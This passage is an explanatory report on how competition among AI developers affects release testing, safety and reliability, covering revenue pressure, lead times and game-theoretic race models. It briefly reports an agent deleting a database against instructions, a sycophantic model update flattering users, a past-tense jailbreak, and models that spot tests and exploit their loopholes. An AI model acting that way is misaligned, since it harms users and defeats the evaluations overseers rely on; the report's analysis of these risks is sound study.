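# How market pressure affects the safety and reliability of AI products

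## What it means to release a safe and reliable AI system

Market pressure on an AI company is the push from rivals, investors and customers to release a product soon and sell it cheaply. It matters for safety and reliability because a company learns whether a product is fit for use mainly by testing it, which takes weeks, staff and computing power. Most of these products run on general-purpose AI models, which are programs trained on huge collections of text, images or sound. These models can hold a conversation, write computer code or summarise a contract. Some work as agents, carrying out whole tasks on a computer, such as making a purchase, with little human supervision.

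A developer is a company that trains a model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A deployer, such as a bank with a chatbot on its website, builds a product or process on a model, usually one that another company trained. Google is both, since it trains its own models and puts them into its search engine.

### Safety and reliability

A safe AI system is unlikely to cause harm through misuse or malfunction. A reliable one consistently does its intended job under the conditions its makers had in mind. Both definitions follow the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which summarizes research on general-purpose AI with guidance from more than 100 experts.

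A product can be safe or reliable without being both. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, in slides for a 2019 conference, gives the battery fires on the Boeing 787 as an example. One module on the aircraft detected smoke in the battery bay and ran the fans and ducts that would blow it overboard. A separate power unit monitored battery voltage and, when it was low, shut down various electronics, including the ventilation. In a battery fire, the smoke then had no way out. Every piece of software had met its requirements, so the system was reliable, but the requirements were unsafe.

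Safety and reliability overlap more in AI agents, because a simple mistake can do damage before anyone notices it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the case of an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a working database despite instructions not to. It also cites an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people, in which unreliability was the most common worry about AI.

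They propose a way to measure reliability separately from ability. To measure consistency, they run the same task several times, take the share of successes *p* and compute (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0, because the score measures only whether a user can know what to expect. To measure robustness, they check whether performance holds up when a tool stops responding, or when a customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". To measure predictability, they check whether the agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

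Rabanser and colleagues applied these measures to 15 models on two sets of tasks and found that reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy had risen much faster. Bengio and colleagues, however, report that AI systems have generally become more reliable since January 2025, with fewer fabricated answers. The two findings probably conflict less than they appear to, because a model that makes fewer mistakes is more reliable in the everyday sense, but Rabanser and colleagues would count much of that gain as accuracy.

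They also score safety, in the narrow sense of how much damage an agent does while attempting a legitimate task. They multiply the probability that the agent breaks a rule by the average severity when it does, then subtract the result from 1. An agent that behaves well in 99% of tasks and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would get 0.99, which looks excellent, so they keep the safety score out of the overall average.

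### Why AI is harder to vouch for than ordinary software

Developers of an AI model choose the training data and a mathematical objective, and the training process adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its output scores well. The objective only approximates what the developers want. Predicting the next word of a text, for instance, is not the same as giving accurate and helpful answers. Researchers often cannot trace how a given input led to a given output, whereas programmers write the rules of ordinary software line by line, and someone can usually find the line at fault when the program misbehaves. Aviation regulators in the United States can work to a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, but according to Bengio and colleagues, nobody can yet give a robust, quantified assurance of that kind for an AI system.

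The same request can also get different answers. A language model builds its reply piece by piece, normally selecting each piece partly at random from a list of likely continuations. The answers can vary even when an engineer sets the randomness to zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) reports a test of this on an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. The company's researchers sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 word-pieces. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight as New York City.

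The answers varied because of traffic on the server. A server processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests in a batch affects the order in which the chip adds up numbers. Since the chip rounds as it adds, a different order gives a slightly different sum, which is occasionally enough to change which word the model chooses. Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations to keep the order fixed, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The new code was slower. In a separate trial with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, although the researchers had not tried hard to optimise the code. The variation did no harm in this case, as both birthplaces are right, but when an agent places orders, one different word early on can lead to a different purchase.

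Unlike a tax program, which accepts numbers in boxes, a chatbot accepts anything people type, in any language and for purposes its makers never considered. No list of test questions can cover all of these uses. Bengio and colleagues describe research in which users got past a model's safety training by putting a harmful request into the past tense. Safeguards, the measures that lower a model's risk in use, can also fail in languages that were rare in the training data.

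Training a model to behave differently in one setting can also change its behaviour in others. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how training models to offer a "Nerdy" personality inadvertently gave high rewards to metaphors about goblins and similar creatures. The Nerdy setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. During training, however, the mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without that setting, where the reward did not apply. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, but the tendency grew stronger in the next model because its training had started before the company found the cause.

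Goblins are a nuisance at worst, but the same kind of spillover can be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models further to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard tests hardly changed, so a company that relied on those tests would have had no warning.

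### From trained model to customer

Suppose an airline buys access to another company's model for a chatbot that answers passengers' questions. The model's developer first collects and cleans the training data, then trains the model for weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. It then refines the model with further examples and feedback, alternating between training and testing until the results meet its specifications.

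The developer runs pre-release evaluations, which test the model's abilities, behaviour and safeguards. It may also bring in red teams, people who deliberately try to make the model fail or do harm. Both are part of assurance, which means the evidence that a system is safe and reliable enough for its use, as well as the work of producing that evidence. In aviation and nuclear engineering, the evidence often goes into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes a safety case as a document that engineers maintain from the start of development until they take the system out of service.

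Safety cases do not transfer neatly to AI. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that engineers devised them for systems that follow a specification and behave the same way every time. AI developers have begun to write them, but unevenly, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (November 2025 update). It cites an OECD review of 20 organisations, few of which disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether their documented controls worked in practice.

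The next step is the release decision, in which named people decide, on the evidence they have, whether the system goes to users. They can hold it back, release it to everyone, or choose a staged release, which starts with a small group and widens as evidence comes in. The evidence may well conflict, as it did in April 2025, when OpenAI had an update to its GPT-4o model ready. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* recounts that some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was "slightly off", but users who tried it liked it, and the company had no specific test for flattery. *Perils of presence*, from ISPR, reprints OpenAI's later account, in which the company says it weighed good test results against the testers' subjective doubts and made the wrong decision by launching.

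The airline, as the deployer, then connects the model to its fare rules and booking system, writes the chatbot's instructions, and may add filters for unwanted content. It can test the result in a closed environment or with a few passengers before making its own release decision. It makes that decision with less knowledge than the developer, since developers keep much of what they know about training data and safety problems to themselves.

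Both companies need to monitor the system from launch. The airline can see whether passengers get correct answers about fares, while the developer sees patterns across many customers and can change or withdraw the model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company released a GPT-4o update on 25 April and began to roll it back on 28 April, after the model had started to flatter users, feed their anger and urge them into impulsive actions. A deployer has to watch for such changes even if it has altered nothing itself, because an update to the underlying model can change its product.

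If an airline's chatbot invents a discount, the passenger will complain to the airline, and the law also tends to hold the airline responsible. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts, regulators and insurers are making businesses pay for the errors of the chatbots they use. Responsibility for faults that begin in the model is less settled, because harm is often hard to trace to a particular design choice, and the developer, the deployer and the user may each have contributed to it.

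### What delay costs and who bears the harm

Some of the harm done with AI products falls on people other than the company and its customers, so the company does not pay for it. Economists call this an external cost. For example, a customer might use an image generator to make a fake sexual picture of a classmate. The customer gets what he asked for and the company collects its fee, but the harm falls on the classmate, who had no part in the sale and did not consent to the picture.

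External costs can change whether a company gains financially by delaying a release. Suppose another week of testing would cost a company $1 million in lost sales and prevent, on average, $3 million of harm. If the company had to pay for all of that harm, it would save money by waiting. But if outsiders bore $2.5 million of the same harm, the company would avoid only $500,000 in costs by testing, so it would do better financially to release at once.

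More testing does not bring certainty, and each further gain in confidence costs more. To be 95% sure that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, a tester needs about 3,000 trials in a row without a failure. For less than one failure in a million uses, the tester needs about three million. Both figures assume that the trials resemble real use, which is hard to ensure when users can type anything. Some faults will show up only after release, however long the company waits, and a rival may take its customers in the meantime.

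A company has to decide how much evidence to gather before releasing an AI system, while every week of delay hurts its business. People who study the industry have two broad views of how competition affects this decision. Some think it erodes safety, because a company that stops to test loses ground to companies that don't. Others think customers reward safety, because they prefer to buy from companies whose products they can trust.

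## How competition turns into release deadlines

An AI developer with the best model can expect a rival to match it within months, sometimes weeks. Longer testing before release shortens the time in which the company can sell something nobody else offers.

### How long a lead lasts

Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), ranked it third overall, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. It scored one point more than Google's previous model, cost $6.44 per test task on average instead of $7.76, and took about 21 minutes per task instead of 36. Some new models mainly cut the price or waiting time rather than making a large advance, but each still requires a decision about whether to release it.

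These rankings change quickly. According to FutureSearch, two earlier Google models, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, took first place on the Artificial Analysis index at launch. By August 2026, Google's best models were about 15 points behind the leaders and outside the top 15. Three months later, the company had risen to third place.

Developers of closed models also have to stay ahead of open-weight models, which are often cheaper. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures that lead as the number of days between the release of an open-weight model and the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model in early December 2026, was 64 days behind when it came out on 4 November. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had come out.

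These leads have not clearly become shorter. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, Kimi K3 was 95, and Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, was 175. Raschka points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the real gaps longer. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) similarly puts the gap at about four months. It also reports that in September the best open-weight model scored three points below the closed leader at 60% of the price.

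Leads could shrink if development speeds up. METR, an external evaluator (a body outside the developers that tests models or reviews safety claims), studied this at Anthropic for 11 weeks. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models are improving on clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as they used to. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

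The size of the speed-up is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's central estimate as 1.9 times the old pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. A gap in ability that used to take six months to close would take a little over four if every developer sped up by 1.4 times, or three if they all doubled their pace.

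Competition also affected what METR could publish. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to share its main conclusions, but outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning behind them.

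### Why developers need to keep growing

Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion the quarter before and $1.4 billion a year earlier. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports these figures from the company's pre-IPO filings. Quarterly growth slowed from about 144% to 47%, and an operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on computing power bought under short-term contracts, which costs far more than capacity reserved years ahead.

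Anthropic has since committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing power and infrastructure. That equals about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. The payments are due over a long period, but Anthropic can hardly meet them unless its sales keep growing fast.

Still, a few weeks' delay would not put Anthropic in danger of running out of money. It had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, counting cash, short-term investments and a credit line. It was also making a profit, excluding share-based pay and some charitable charges. The financial pressure comes from what investors and suppliers expect over the next few years, so Anthropic can afford to wait if its managers are willing to disappoint them.

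Customers can also leave gradually. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that Anthropic earns most of its revenue by charging for the amount of text its models process, and a smaller part from subscriptions. A business that pays by use can often send some of its work to a rival's model without ending its contract. Prices are also under pressure. Nolan reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

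The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a year) was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026 and had hardly changed in two months. But OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

Mills (2026) reports in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that both companies have been preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of several trillion dollars. A $2 trillion valuation of Anthropic would be about 29 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, which makes sense only if investors expect revenue to multiply. Mills writes that such valuations pressure the companies to keep offering better models.

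She also cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that more than $7 trillion will go into expanding AI over the next five years, and argues that the leading developers must outpace competitors to profit from that spending. Her conclusion is less certain than the scale of the investment, because a company can also become profitable by lowering its costs or serving a market its rivals neglect. Frequent price cuts could also leave even the winner of the race with thin margins.

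### What a day of waiting costs

Anthropic's revenue of $17 billion a quarter is about $187 million a day. If a new model would raise that revenue by 5%, a figure chosen only for illustration, each day of delay would cost the company about $9 million in sales. A week of further testing would cost about $65 million, and four weeks about $260 million.

The loss in profit would be smaller than the loss in revenue, because serving more customers requires more computing power. If computing costs took half of the extra revenue, each day of delay would reduce profit by less than $5 million. But some customers who choose a rival during the delay may stay with it, so the company could keep losing their business after launch.

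The cost of delaying a launch depends heavily on what ends the company's lead. Suppose a rival working independently will match the new model in 93 days, whenever the company launches it. The model would earn about $870 million extra before then if launched today, and four weeks of testing first would forfeit 30% of that. If the rival needed 180 days, the same four weeks would still cost $260 million, but that would be only 16% of the extra earnings.

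The calculation changes if the rival can start catching up only after the launch, for instance by studying the finished product. The 93 days then begin whenever the company releases the model, so waiting four weeks would postpone the income rather than reduce it. Most real cases probably fall between these two scenarios, but managers who believe several rivals are close to the same result have reason to treat each day of delay as lost income.

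None of these figures includes the cost of a bad launch. OpenAI had to start withdrawing its April 2025 update to GPT-4o three days after releasing it, and a worse fault could cost a company far more than the sales it gained by hurrying. Release decisions are difficult because the finance department can estimate the cost of waiting to the nearest million, but nobody can predict with similar confidence what another week of testing would find.

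### How the pressure reaches staff

Some deadlines begin as public promises. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that the flagship Gemini 3.5 Pro would arrive in June 2026. It had still not arrived in early September, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026), and people in the industry were asking whether Google could catch up. When a new Meta model overtook every Google model on the Artificial Analysis index, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexander Wang, publicly mocked Google with "gemini who?".

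The episode shows that people notice when a model is late, but also that a large developer can miss its date by months. Outsiders do not know whether Google delayed the model for safety testing or because it was not good enough.

Developers often launch close together, but this could easily be chance rather than deliberate timing. For example, Artificial Analysis published its article on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models on 17 November 2026, a day before Google released Neon. If Google releases four models in 49 days, and no two come out close together, 12 of those days fall on a Google launch or within a day of one. A rival that picked its date at random would launch that close about one time in four.

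Better evidence that a rival affected a release date comes from December 2025, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. Google's Gemini 3 had just overtaken OpenAI's models on many tests. Altman told employees to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and put off other projects, including advertising. The Verge reported that OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-5.2, later in December but moved the release earlier because of the competition. The model came out on 11 December.

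OpenAI disputed part of this. Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, told reporters that the code red had helped with the release but was not the reason for its timing, and that the model had been in development for months. The two accounts are compatible, since a company can work on a model for months and still move the launch by a week or two when a rival gets ahead. Even if The Verge is right that competition moved the date, that does not by itself show that OpenAI dropped any tests.

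When computing power is scarce, teams inside a company compete for it, because developers train models, test them and serve customers on similar chips. In the third quarter, Anthropic was so short of capacity that it paid high prices for more at short notice. In such a quarter, a safety team that wants another large round of tests may need chips that the company could use to serve paying customers or train the next model.

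Employee pay can also add to the pressure to release. Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares, so an employee who argues for a delay may be acting against her own financial interest, at least in the short term. Owning shares could also make employees more cautious, because a serious accident would hurt the share price, and people who own shares for years have more reason to worry about that than people who receive a bonus at launch.

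Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, told Mills that AI companies are in a "continuous process of conflicted feelings" about whether they should stop. He believes that nobody can expand AI safely at present, and his impression comes from current employees who wanted to hear the talks he has given since leaving, so it is weak evidence of how common such doubts are. Mills also reports the opposite view, held by President Trump and others, that companies can make AI safe and that the threat of civil or criminal liability gives them a reason to.

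### What experts think of the danger

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent survey on the subject. In late 2025, the researchers asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI over the following five years. They used the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", which the researchers defined as a race to develop and deploy AI for strategic or economic advantage that makes the release of unsafe, error-prone systems more likely.

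Participants gave competitive dynamics an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, tied for the highest with two other risks: dangerous AI capabilities, and cyberattacks and weapons. On average, they estimated a 16.6% chance that competitive dynamics would lead to a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as they were, and a 7% chance if they took practical, affordable precautions. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

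That was one of the largest falls among the 24 risks. It may mean the participants think competition is relatively easy to manage. Saeri and colleagues caution that it may also reflect precautions already under way, or the high initial estimate, which had more room to drop.

The numbers are weak evidence about how AI companies behave. They are averages of personal beliefs, and Saeri and colleagues say they should not be read as measured frequencies. The definition covers races between governments as well as between companies. Participants may also have understood "catastrophe" differently, with one who put the chance at 20% thinking of a costly crash in financial markets and another thinking of mass deaths.

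The ranking also depended on the question. Only participants with expertise in a risk rated its severity, but when all participants could name their top three concerns, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common choices. The survey shows that many specialists take the danger of competition seriously, but it cannot show whether competition has led companies to test less.

Saeri and colleagues attribute the danger to a collective-action problem, in which a developer that slows down for safety falls behind its rivals while much of the benefit goes to others. Their participants mentioned race pressures and the advantages of moving first when explaining their ratings.

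Bengio and colleagues report that, as of February 2026, most measures to manage the risks were voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to make some of them legal requirements. Twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. In these frameworks, a developer sets out which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Where these frameworks are the only rules, a company that wants to launch sooner can change its own.

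Reliable testing before release has also become harder, because models now more often distinguish a test from real use and more often exploit loopholes in the tests. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, because abilities improve quickly while evidence about risks emerges slowly. Companies face a similar problem on a shorter timescale, since they need more testing to reach the same confidence just when their leads over competitors may be getting shorter.

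A direct check of whether competition shortens testing would compare how long developers tested their models when a rival was about to launch with how long they tested them at quieter times. Saeri and colleagues did not make this comparison, and outsiders could not easily make it because companies rarely publish the start and end dates of their tests.

### Whether late companies lose customers

Google's experience in 2026 gives only limited support to the belief that customers will go to whoever launches first, which is much of the argument for releasing quickly. Its flagship model, due in June, had not appeared by September. Yet Aragon Research's *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2* reports that Google had a record second quarter and that businesses were using its models more. Traffic had reached 22 billion tokens, or fragments of text, per minute.

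Google is an unusual case, however, because it released four of its smaller, cheaper Flash models while customers waited for the flagship, and it has large search and cloud computing businesses to fall back on. Aragon Research also reports that Google was moving to monthly releases, and interprets this as an admission that one or two a year were too slow for business customers. Even after a good quarter, Google's managers evidently did not think they could take their time.

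Open-weight developers are a better test because they have mostly arrived months after the leaders. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that took Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. They report that Fireworks, which runs models for other businesses, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026, twice the volume OpenAI's service for software developers handled in late March.

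The comparison is rough because the dates are months apart and a token brings in less revenue on a cheap model than on an expensive one. Still, many customers were willing to use models that came out late. They had been less willing to use some earlier open-weight models. Cloutier and colleagues write that hardly anyone used DeepSeek-R1 for valuable work, despite the attention it received in January 2025. By their account, latecomers began to win business once their models were good enough for the job and much cheaper.

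This result suggests that a company does not lose its place in the market just because it launches second. But it also means that a leading developer can charge high prices only while its model does something that cheaper ones cannot, which gives it a strong reason to release the next model quickly. Cloutier and colleagues describe a fear in the industry that models will become interchangeable, with disastrous effects on the profits of the companies that train the best ones.

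A high ranking does not guarantee growth either. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top two positions in November 2026, but OpenAI's revenue was reportedly flat that autumn, while Anthropic's had grown by almost half in the previous quarter.

These cases concern delays of months and differences between whole companies. A developer deciding whether to test for another two weeks needs to know how many customers would leave in that time and how many would later come back. Published figures do not show this, so the developer has to guess, and its guess depends largely on how soon it expects its rivals to launch.

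## How rivals affect each other's caution

Each developer chooses a release date based partly on when it expects its rivals to launch, and its rivals do the same. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, offers a way to work out the outcome. Researchers solve most models of AI races by finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no participant can gain by changing its own choice alone. These models show what would follow if companies faced certain incentives, not whether companies do face them.

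### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of a race to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each developer chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety), and the developer with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety level, wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its system works rather than causing a disaster. A developer that cuts its safety from 0.9 to 0.7 therefore gains 0.2 points on its rivals, but if it wins, the chance of disaster is 30% instead of 10%.

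The race also depends on two other numbers. The first is μ, the maximum capability a developer can have. Each developer's capability falls at random between 0 and μ. When μ is large, capability mostly decides who wins, and a developer gains little by cutting safety. The second number, enmity (*e*), measures how much developers mind losing. A developer values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. At an enmity of 0.4, it regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021, *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*).

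In the simplest case, no developer knows how capable any developer is, including itself. If a developer trims its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and each victory it takes from a rival is worth *s* × *e*. Trimming also makes a disaster more likely, but only if this developer wins, which happens one time in *n* with *n* developers. It stops trimming when the gain per unit of safety trimmed, *se*/μ, equals the loss, 1/*n*. The equilibrium level of safety is therefore μ/(*en*), or complete safety if that exceeds 1.

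With μ at 2 and enmity at its maximum of 1, two developers would both choose complete safety. Three would each choose a safety level of 0.67 out of 1, giving a 33% chance of disaster, and five would choose 0.4, giving 60%. Adding developers makes the race more dangerous because each is less likely to win, and so less likely to be the one whose shortcuts cause the disaster. If the five developers minded losing half as much, with enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster would fall from 60% to 20%.

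Bova and colleagues use this to argue for a "windfall clause", a promise by developers to give away part of any extremely large profits. If the winner gave half of its prize to causes that every developer valued as highly as its own profit, the effective enmity would halve.

The risk of disaster depends heavily on what developers know about their own and each other's capability. With two developers, μ at 2 and enmity at 1, there is no danger if neither knows its own or the other's capability. If each learns only its own, the average chance of disaster is 33%, because a developer that finds it is weak cuts safety to compensate. If both capabilities are public, the chance is 42%. The leader then sets its safety at its lead divided by enmity, the highest level at which the runner-up does not find it worthwhile to take more risk to overtake. At maximum enmity, a leader that is 1 point ahead can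 be completely safe, while one that is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster.

Both results have exceptions. When developers know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, adding competitors can make the race safer, because only weak developers take risks and they rarely beat a large field. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two developers to 1.3% with five. When skill matters little and enmity is low, making all capabilities public can be safer than letting each developer know only its own.

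Nobody has measured μ or *e* for the AI industry, so these percentages do not estimate any real danger. They show only whether each condition raises or lowers it. Another important limitation is that each developer in the model chooses its level of safety once and cannot respond to a rival's choice.

### When companies can watch and respond

Real developers can speed up or slow down as they learn what their rivals are doing. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (top speed). A safety threshold, which represents the progress of safety research or of society's preparations, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1.

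A disaster cannot happen while the more advanced company stays at or below the threshold. Once that company passes the threshold, a disaster can happen at any time, and the danger generally grows the further past it the company goes. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits, whichever was ahead.

Each company's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate β. The companies can race by always going at top speed, or pace themselves by keeping level with the safety threshold. If both slow down from top speed to *g*, each gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)(α − β), because the rival's slowdown makes up for part of the loss. A company that slows down alone gives up a larger amount, (1 − *g*)α.

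Suppose α is 2, β is 1 and safety advances at half of top speed. A company then gives up 0.5 in growth if both companies slow down and 1 if it slows down alone. Fudenberg and Koh express the danger of racing as a single rate, the "effective hazard", and compare it with these two figures.

If the hazard is below 0.5, only racing can last, because the companies lose more from even a joint slowdown than from the danger. If it is above 1, only pacing can last, because a company does better to slow down for a while even when its rival keeps racing. Between 0.5 and 1, either can last. Both companies would be better off pacing, but a company that expects its rival to race does better to race too.

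Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a hazard of 0.9, in which one company starts with a small lead. The leader earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit rate if it slows down until its rival, which never slows, catches up. It earns 0.3448 if it races from the start. Racing earns only about 1.5% more, but that is enough to rule out slowing down alone.

In this model, greater danger leads to more caution because a disaster would destroy the companies' own profits. Faster safety progress and more patient owners also favour restraint. But if the companies start too far above the threshold, the leader may prefer to keep going, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long and the danger would continue in the meantime.

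Fudenberg and Koh then consider what happens when companies hide their progress. Developers can use a new model internally before they release it, so a rival may learn of a breakthrough late. If the delay is six months and a company working safely advances at half of top speed, a company that secretly starts racing can build a lead equal to three months of work at top speed before its rival finds out. The rival can then race too, but it can no longer close the gap.

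In the middle range of danger, pacing therefore lasts only if the delay is short enough. At lower levels of danger, pacing fails however short the delay is, and at higher levels companies can sustain it even if the delay is long. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an external evaluator working inside the companies, such as METR, could shorten the delay by reporting progress on unreleased models.

### Why the models disagree about information

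Armstrong and colleagues find that developers usually take more risks when they know more about one another, whereas Fudenberg and Koh find that openness makes restraint easier. The two models involve different kinds of knowledge. In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, developers learn how strong their rivals are and then make a single choice. Learning that the race is close gives them a reason to cut safety, and their rivals cannot respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's 2026 model, companies see what their rivals do and can respond. A company has less to gain from speeding up because it knows that its rival will notice and do the same.

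Disclosing how capable a developer's model is could give a rival reasons to be both less cautious and more cautious. If an external evaluator reports that the developer's unreleased model is level with the rival's best, the rival learns that the race is close and has a reason to shorten the tests on its next product. But knowing that the developer has not secretly pulled ahead is also a reason for the rival to keep to any slower pace they have agreed on.

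The first effect probably matters more for a single release decision, when launches are weeks apart and companies haven't agreed on a pace. The second should matter more if companies are trying to keep to a limit over several years.

Openness can also backfire among companies that want to stop. An earlier model, in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), assumes that a company that stops can never start again. When the danger is high, each company wants to stop if the other does, but would rather stop second. Somewhat faster detection reduces the downside of waiting for proof that the rival has stopped, which can remove an equilibrium in which both stop at once. Even faster detection restores it.

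Trust also matters in this model, because each company thinks its rival might be the kind that never stops. If that suspicion is strong enough, both companies race until disaster strikes. The paper cites a January 2026 exchange in which an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Executives risk little by making such statements, but the statements fit a situation in which the main obstacle is doubt about the others.

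### How much slower an agreed pace would be

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to quantify the difference between racing and coordination. He models three developers over a "takeoff" period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. If the developers race, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of a catastrophe is 75%. If they follow a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, it lasts 69 months and the chance is 6%.

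Under the common rule, a developer in this model accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard, roughly the total danger over the whole period, by at least 0.25%. That reduction makes up for receiving the profits later.

A developer racing two rivals demands a reduction of 8.3%. It counts only a third of the danger its speed creates, because its rivals bear the rest, and this raises the reduction it demands from 0.25% to 0.75%. The remaining 7.5 percentage points or so come from its hope of beating them to a commercial prize.

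Gan assumes the 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe, taking both from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumes that racing developers spend half of their computing power on making models more capable, then sets the strength of the prize as a motive at whatever level makes them choose that share. This method is bound to make the prize look important, because the prize accounts for whatever the other motives leave unexplained.

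The calculated figure of 69 months depends on how quickly safety research makes AI less dangerous. Gan assumes that researchers keep learning at a steady rate even if work on more capable models almost stops. If they learned nothing in the extra time, developers would not slow down at all, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

Other inputs change the size of the gap. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25%, Gan's formula would give a common-rule period of about 48 months instead of 69. If arriving first mattered half as much, the race would take 29 months. When the full-speed period is shorter than about 13 months, no level of the prize makes racing developers choose the assumed half. A common rule is slower than racing in all the cases Gan reports with safety research as productive as he assumes, so the direction of the result depends less on the inputs than the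 number of months does.

Gan also finds that if one developer alone cuts its research to the coordinated level, 0.06% of its computing power, its rivals reduce theirs from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that a rule for all developers would achieve.

In Gan's model, developers also respond to extra safety work by racing harder, which cancels part of the benefit. When all three must raise their safety research from 5% to 25% of computing power, the risk falls only to 54%. He therefore argues that the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 on safety controls and audits, would not slow the race. The accord could still lower the risk, but the model does not measure how well the audits would work.

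Gan adds to the disagreement about information by finding that if every developer published its research findings immediately, no one could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of the progress it contributed to. Developers would then slow to the pace they would choose if they coordinated, without any rule requiring it. This result depends on developers sharing the advances themselves, whereas in the 2013 model they learn only who is ahead. Gan points out that real publication comes late, leaves much out and also reaches foreign rivals.

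### An experiment with paired players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a race of this kind. They recruited participants online, paired them and asked each to run a company developing a new technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player one step forward and Unsafe one and a half. The choices also earned points:

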